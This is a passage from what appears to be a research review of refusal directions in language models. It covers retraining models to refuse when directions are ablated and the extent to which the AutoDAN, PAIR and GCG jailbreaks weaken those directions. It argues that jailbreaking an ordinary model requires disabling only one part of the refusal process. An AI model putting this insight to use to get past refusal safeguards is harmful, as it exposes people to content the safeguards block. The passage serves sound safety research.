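The 1% figure is less surprising than it seems, because the last round trained the model to refuse under this condition, with all ten directions missing. The figure shows that the training carried over to other prompts, but not that each direction is sufficient. Only three came close to being sufficient when added alone. The last five were barely active on harmful prompts, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that a single direction doesn't capture.

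Jailbreaks weakened the first five directions by 10–58%. AutoDAN and PAIR reduced the first two by more than half but had less effect on the other three, while GCG reduced all five by only 10–15%. This is consistent with the remaining signals keeping the model refusing, but confirming it would require restoring or removing those signals during each attack. These results are the best evidence in this group of studies for redundant pathways, but the redundancy is in the refusal of specially trained models, not in jailbreaks.

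Ordinary safety training probably doesn't create such backups, because it never disables a working refusal mechanism, and a model that already refuses reliably gains little from learning a second one. This would explain why removing a single direction often prevented refusal in ordinary models, even though Wollschläger and colleagues found several. It would also mean that a jailbreak of an ordinary model needs to disable only one part of the process that leads to refusal. The shared fall in the refusal direction doesn't show which part, because an attack that hides the harm at an earlier stage would also lower the refusal signal.
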